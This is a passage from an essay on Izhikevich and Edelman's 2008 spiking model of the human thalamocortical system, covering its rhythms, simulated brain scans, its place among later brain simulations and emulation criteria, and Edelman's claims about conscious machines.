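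These rhythms are only weak evidence that the anatomy is right, because simple networks of spiking neurons also develop delta, alpha and gamma rhythms, as Izhikevich and Edelman note. They found it remarkable that different areas had different rhythms. The regions corresponding to motor and somatosensory cortex, for example, had a strong beta rhythm of about 20 cycles per second. Since every area had the same microcircuit, they inferred that the differences must come largely from the white matter.

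The inference is plausible, but it depends on ruling out the microcircuits as the cause, and they were identical only at the start. By the time of the recordings, STDP had been changing the synapses for up to an hour. Differences in long-range input may well have caused those changes, in which case the white matter would still be the ultimate cause. A direct test would keep the local circuits and rewire the long-range connections at random. If the beta rhythm then moved or disappeared, the white matter would be responsible. The main text doesn't report such a control or state whether the beta rhythm appeared in the same areas with both brain scans.

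The 2008 result suggests that long-range wiring can be enough to give areas different rhythms. Even if that is right about the model, wiring may not be the main reason areas differ in the human brain, where local circuits vary too. Demirtaş and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Heterogeneity across Human Cortex Shapes Large-Scale Neural Dynamics*, built a model of the human cortex in which local circuit properties varied between regions according to an MRI map. After fitting it to scans of people at rest, they concluded that this variation helps to organise activity across the cortex.

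The slow activity consisted of waves that appeared and disappeared spontaneously in different parts of the cortex. They extended up to a centimetre and travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. Researchers had measured similar waves in slices of cortex and in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats. Waves in the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys and in the visual cortex of turtles are faster. The paper's statement that the model's wave speeds resemble those in living mammals is therefore true of only some recordings.

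### Simulated brain scans

Izhikevich and Edelman also calculated the blood-oxygen signal that a functional MRI scanner would detect at each point on the model's cortical surface. They kept only the slow fluctuations, between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second, and measured how the signal at each point correlated with the signal in the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline towards the back of the brain.

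Activity in some regions rose and fell with activity in the posterior cingulate, and in others it did the opposite. Izhikevich and Edelman compared this pattern with one that Michael Fox and colleagues (2005) had found in people at rest, in which two networks fluctuate in opposite directions. The network that includes the posterior cingulate is usually less active during demanding tasks, and the other is usually more active. The authors write that their results "resemble" the human ones, but they give no numerical measure of the match in the main text.

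There is also a dispute about the human data. Fox and colleagues had used global signal regression, a method for removing fluctuations that affect the whole brain, such as those due to breathing. The method averages the signal over the whole brain and subtracts from each location whatever part of its signal follows this average. If r_i is the signal that remains at location i, then the remaining signals add up to zero at every moment. For any chosen location s, it follows that

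Σ_i cov(r_s, r_i) = 0

where cov is the covariance, which is positive if two signals tend to rise and fall together and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. The sum includes the covariance of r_s with itself, which is always positive, so at least one of the others has to be negative. In a brain with only two regions, the remaining signals would be exact mirror images, even if the original signals had risen and fallen together almost perfectly.

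In 2009 Kevin Murphy and colleagues argued on these grounds that the method could create opposed networks where none exist. Fox's group replied that some of the opposition is present before the regression. The arithmetic also does not determine which regions are negative, so a consistent arrangement across people still needs an explanation.

How much this matters for the model depends on whether Izhikevich and Edelman also removed a global signal. They say they followed Fox and colleagues, but their main text mentions only the filtering and the correlation. A simulation has no breathing or head movements to correct for, so they would have had little reason to remove one. If they didn't, the model itself produced the negative correlations, and the dispute affects only the human data they compared it with. If they did, removing it made some negative correlations inevitable, and only their locations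 can count as evidence.

Izhikevich and Edelman note that their findings on slow fluctuations also resemble those of a theoretical study by Christopher Honey and colleagues (2007), who simulated the connections between regions of macaque cortex without simulating individual spikes. These fluctuations may therefore depend mostly on the large-scale wiring, and a model could reproduce them even if its cortical layers and dendrites were wrong.

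### Untested: senses, tasks and behaviour

The model did not receive sensory signals, perform a task or control a body in any of these experiments. Izhikevich and Edelman regarded comparing its responses to input with those of real cortex as part of the validation still to be done. The results from spontaneous activity are a poor guide to the outcome of that comparison, because thalamic input greatly changed the reliability of spikes in Nolte and colleagues' model.

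In the abstract of his 2009 lecture *Large scale model of the human brain*, Izhikevich promised results on simulated lesions, strokes and tumours, and on how sleep rhythms affect plasticity, learning and memory. The abstract does not give those results or mention any experiments with sensory input or behaviour.

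## Its place in brain simulation, brain emulation and the debate on conscious machines

People often confuse the 2008 model with an earlier simulation that Izhikevich finished on 27 October 2005. According to *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, a note from Izhikevich's website, the earlier network had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. That is 100,000 times as many neurons as the 2008 model. One second of its activity took 50 days to compute on 27 processors, so it ran 4.32 million times slower than real time.

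The Neurosciences Institute presented the 2005 run as a benchmark for the computing resources a model of this size would need. In a text that Gruber (2013) reproduces, it called the network a simpler version of its thalamocortical model, with the same anatomy but no plasticity. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, but it could not have repeated the main experiments of 2008. The later model needed half an hour of simulated time with STDP before it could sustain its own firing, which would have taken about 246 years at the speed of the 2005 run.

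*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) explains that so few processors could handle so many synapses because the program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. Storage would have taken 10,000 terabytes at ten bytes per synapse. Regenerating the connections probably also explains the lack of plasticity, because a program that rebuilds each synapse from a fixed rule has nowhere to record changes in its strength.

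The phrase "the size of the human brain" refers to the run's total number of neurons. Most of a human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which the run left out. It placed the full number in the thalamus and a cortical sheet of 300 by 300 mm, which works out at more than a million neurons per square millimetre, compared with about 100,000 in the human cortex.

According to the student newspaper TCU 360, Izhikevich told an audience at Texas Christian University that a model of this size might run in real time by 2016 on just under a million processors. Each processor would have had to be more than 100 times as fast as those of 2005.

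### Size and realism

Larger simulations preceded the 2008 model. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2006 simulation with 22 million neurons of six compartments each, and a 2007 simulation that used 8 million neurons of Izhikevich's simple type and ran only ten times slower than real time.

Much larger networks followed. *The Cat Is Out of the Bag* (2009), by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM, described one with roughly twice as many neurons as they estimated for a cat's cortex. In 2013 researchers from RIKEN in Japan and the Jülich research centre in Germany simulated a slightly larger one on the K computer, then one of the world's fastest. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) used only a few million neurons in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, while Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated 86 billion in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. In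 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a detailed model of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008 | 1 million | almost 0.5 billion | about 500 | Several compartments |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | about 5,500 | Single point |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | about 6,000 | Single point |
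| Pronold and colleagues, 2024 | 3.5 million | 43 billion | about 12,300 | Single point |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 560 | Single point |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 2,900 | Many compartments |

Neuron count is a poor measure of how closely these models resemble a brain. The K computer's network had 1,700 times as many neurons as the 2008 model, but its builders connected them at random because they wanted to test the computer and its software. Lu and colleagues' model had 86,000 times as many neurons, but each received hardly more synapses than a neuron in the 2008 model.

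Pronold and colleagues instead simulated only one square millimetre from each of 34 areas in one hemisphere, but gave each patch its full number of neurons and synapses. Random input replaced signals from the rest of the brain, including the thalamus. They object that both the 2008 model and that of Lu and colleagues cut the number of synapses per neuron, which probably changes how activity correlates across the network. They also object that both give every area the same average number of inputs per neuron, although real areas differ.

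Full density alone did not make the activity realistic, because the activity also depended on the strength of the synapses. When synapses between areas were as strong as those within them, activity in different areas was barely correlated, unlike in human brain scans. Pronold and colleagues improved the match by strengthening the synapses between areas, but some groups of neurons were still nearly silent while others fired implausibly fast.

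### Simulation and emulation

A simulation in the strict sense reproduces what a system does. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing.

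Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for emulation, also from 2008, does not cite the model but does use Izhikevich's other work. It reprints his 2004 comparison of neuron models and treats simplified neurons as a possible shortcut for emulation, provided that the biophysics they omit does not affect things like exact spike timing. It calls the 2005 run "rather ill suited for brain emulation" because it regenerated its connections. That judgement seems right, since an emulation is meant to preserve a particular brain's connections.

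The 2008 model stored its connections, but they were not those of any particular brain. Although one of the scans was of Izhikevich's own brain, the model was not even a crude copy of him. The scan supplied only the folds of the cortex and the routes of large fibre bundles, which two people could share without having any memories in common.

Zanichelli and colleagues set five minimum requirements for an emulation. For the first, the full report requires at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons, and its online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95 per cent. The model falls far short, because its million neurons are about 0.001 per cent of the number in a human brain.

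The model also lacks an accurate connectome, a map of connections at the level of single synapses, and uses statistical estimates from cat cortex instead. Nobody could have produced such a map for a mammal in 2008, and nobody had by 2025, when the largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covered one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. That volume contained 523 million detected synapses, slightly more than the model's entire cortex.

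The model does well on the other three requirements. Its 22 cell types provide the required diversity, although it has no non-neuronal cells. Its neurons have compartments, which is more detail than the required minimum of a single point. It computes individual spikes in steps of a fraction of a millisecond, so it meets the requirement to work at the timescale of spiking.

So the model meets three of the five requirements but fails the two that tie a model to an actual brain. By this standard, models of the fruit fly are closer to emulation, although they have about a seventh as many neurons, because they cover nearly all of the fly's 140,000 neurons and can use its connectome. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy separately,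 so a model that met all five requirements would only be a candidate for emulation.

The model's sensitivity to a single spike might seem to rule out emulation altogether. If any error in the starting state eventually changes every spike, no scan could be good enough. In a chaotic system, a small error δ typically grows at first as δe^(λt), so it reaches a noticeable size Δ after

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

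More accurate measurement would extend the prediction only slightly, because the length of time that can be predicted grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. For example, if errors grew tenfold every 100 milliseconds, a scan a thousand times as accurate would add only 300 milliseconds.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this makes a strict definition unworkable, under which the copy must keep producing the same output as the original. But they point out that real brains work despite a good deal of noise, and they suggest a softer standard that only requires the emulation's errors to be smaller than that noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original might have, though not necessarily as it did.

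I think the softer standard is right, because even an exact biological duplicate would soon diverge from the original. This standard is hard to test in people, since nobody can restart a person from the same state to see how much their behaviour would vary anyway. An emulation would also have to reproduce whatever stays reliable despite the chaos, such as the precisely timed responses to touch described earlier.

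Pronold and colleagues found similar sensitivity in their network. When they added one spike and left the random input unchanged, firing changed in every area within 50 milliseconds. That figure is not directly comparable with the 400 milliseconds of the 2008 experiment, because Pronold and colleagues recorded the first spike to appear or disappear, while Izhikevich and Edelman waited for the activity of the whole network to diverge.

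### What large simulations are good for

If the model is not an emulation, its value depends on what researchers can learn from a less complete simulation. In *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models* (2014), Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argue that such models are useful only if modellers tie them closely to behaviour and can vary the level of detail. They are wary of projects that settle on one "correct" level and expect interesting behaviour to emerge. Eliasmith's own model, Spaun (2012), had 2.5 million simple neurons, about the same scale as the 2008 model. It could recognise handwritten digits, remember lists of them and write its answers with a simulated arm.

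Matteo Colombo makes a related complaint in *Why build a virtual brain?* (2016). He writes that a large simulation may display emergent properties such as rhythms, but that these give little insight into cognition, and researchers may learn more about the computer system than about the brain.

Gaute Einevoll and colleagues defend large simulations in *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (2019). Neuroscientists know a lot about single neurons and whole systems, and they think simulation will probably be indispensable for connecting the two. Einevoll and colleagues treat the simulator as a tool and the networks that researchers run on it as hypotheses. A network should predict electrical, magnetic and optical signals as well as spikes, so that experimenters can compare it with several kinds of recording and reject it if it fails.

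The disagreement is over whether a model must do something before it can explain anything. For cognition, Eliasmith and Trujillo seem to me to have the better case. A network that receives no input and performs no task cannot show how a brain recognises a face, however realistic its rhythms are. Edelman's argument for simulation has the same problem. He says in a magazine article (Friedman 2009, *Reverse Engineering the Brain*) that neuroscientists "can't really sample every neuron and every synapse as they are performing a behavior". A simulation makes every neuron visible, but this model performed no behaviour during which to observe them.

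The case for simulation is stronger for questions about network dynamics. The one-spike experiment led to predictions that other researchers could compare with recordings and more detailed models, and the simulated scanner signal is the kind of output that Einevoll and colleagues recommend.

Izhikevich has since moved away from biological detail. The "first pillar" of his *Spiking Manifesto* (2025) is to "abstract away from individual neurons". The manifesto treats the pattern of spikes in a group of neurons as the basic unit and describes it by listing one spike time per neuron, assuming that each fires exactly once. It leaves out the voltage equations and compartments that took up most of the computing in the 2008 model.

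A set of look-up tables turns one layer's spike times into the next layer's. For each table, the program compares the spike times of a few pairs of neurons. A table with three comparisons has eight rows. If the answers to "did the first neuron fire later?" are no, yes and yes, they form the binary number 011, or 3, so the program retrieves row 3. It adds this row to those retrieved from the other tables, and the sum gives the next layer's spike times. This needs no matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the computing in current AI models, and Izhikevich hopes for a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

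The idea of polychronous activity, in which information lies in the order and timing of spikes, survives from the earlier work. Sixty neurons that fire once each can do so in 60! different orders, more than the number of particles in the visible universe. That is an upper limit for a noiseless system. If two spikes are a fraction of a millisecond apart and their timing varies by more than that, their order carries little information, so a real network could use far fewer orders.

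The manifesto suggests that much of the detail in the 2008 model may be unnecessary for computing with spikes. This does not refute the model, because the manifesto is mainly about building efficient machines rather than explaining how a cortex works.

### Edelman's claims about consciousness

Edelman thought that people could build a conscious artifact. In 2006 he described the steps towards one to a working group at the institute, and Krichmar (2021) set them out in *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, using notes taken at the meeting. In a recorded interview, *Conscious artifacts*, Edelman compared the prospect with the search for intelligent life in space and said that it should not terrify anyone.

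In 2009 Edelman linked the new model to the idea of a conscious machine. He told Friedman that once stimulated, it "takes off on its own and is constantly active". He went further in a *Discover* magazine interview, *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* (Kruglinski, 2009). There he listed the model's continual firing, its beta and gamma waves and its resting state, and said that these properties "are necessary to the idea of a conscious artifact". Because of the continual firing, he added, "the brain is already speaking to itself". The blog Preposterous Universe quoted the passage that May in a post called *Another Step Toward Skynet*.

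Friedman also writes that the model includes circuitry from the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming long-term memories, but Izhikevich and Edelman's paper describes none. Friedman may have confused the model with Darwin XI, one of the institute's robots, which had a simulated hippocampus and used it to learn mazes.

Edelman said "necessary", not "sufficient". How much evidence a necessary property provides depends on how often it occurs without the thing in question. If C stands for "the system is conscious" and N for a property that every conscious system has, Bayes' rule gives

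P(C | N) = P(C) / [P(C) + P(N | not C) × (1 − P(C))]

Suppose someone starts with a 1 per cent credence that a network is conscious, and assumes that every conscious network has a certain property. If 90 per cent of unconscious networks also have the property, finding it raises the credence only to 1.1 per cent. If 1 per cent of them have it, the credence rises to about 50 per cent.

The properties that Edelman listed are common. Even simple networks of spiking neurons, which few people would call conscious, can sustain their own firing and produce rhythms. Spontaneous cortical activity also continues in dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics. The model's strongest rhythms included the slow delta waves typical of sleep, so if its activity resembled any human state, that state may well have been one with little or no consciousness.

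Edelman's wider views required more than intrinsic activity. He told Friedman that the brain is "embodied", and that brain and body are embedded in an environment that supplies the rewards that guide an animal's choices. The institute applied this idea in its Darwin robots. Darwin VII picked up striped and spotted blocks and sensed how well each conducted electricity, which served as taste. A built-in value system treated high conductance as a reward and strengthened the connections that had been active, until the robot chose only the rewarding pattern.

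The 2008 model had no body or environment, so its dopamine system had nothing to reward. Edelman was working on combining brain simulation with robotics. He told Friedman that his group had built a computer, about ten inches by three, that could run a brain simulation inside a robot.

Whether consciousness needs a body is disputed. Dreamers have vivid experiences while largely cut off from their senses and unable to move. A defender of Edelman can reply that a dreamer's brain developed in a body and learned from it, which the model's network never did. Tononi would raise a different objection. On his theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes inside a system, so a program on an ordinary computer would not be conscious even if it perfectly simulated a brain and its body.

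Seth (2009) offers modellers a more useful approach: looking for neural processes that help explain particular properties of conscious experience. Seth names four properties that artificial systems could help explain, which are dynamical complexity, having a point of view, emotion and mood, and volition. Only dynamical complexity, the mixture of integration and variety central to the dynamic core hypothesis, could readily be measured in the 2008 model.

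Izhikevich and Edelman knew the available measures well. With Seth and George Reeke, they had compared three of them in *Theories and measures of consciousness* (2006). Neural complexity divides a system into two parts in every possible way and averages how much the activity of one part reveals about the other. Information integration, Tononi's measure, looks for the division across which the parts affect each other least. Causal density is the share of ordered pairs of elements in which the past of one helps to predict the other:

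causal density = α / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of elements and α the number of pairs with a significant influence. With a million neurons there are about 10^12 pairs to test. The other two measures scale much worse, because n elements can be divided into two groups in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways. That is more than 500 million ways for 30 elements, and for a million elements the number has about 301,000 digits. Researchers would have to group the neurons into areas first, and the result would depend on the grouping.

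The four authors concluded that no single measure captures the complexity of the systems that underlie consciousness. They also showed that a simple, fully connected network can reach any score on information integration, however high, if it is large enough. A high score for the 2008 model would therefore not have shown that it was conscious, but it would have tested Edelman's theory more directly than continual firing did. The main text of the 2008 paper reports none of the three measures.
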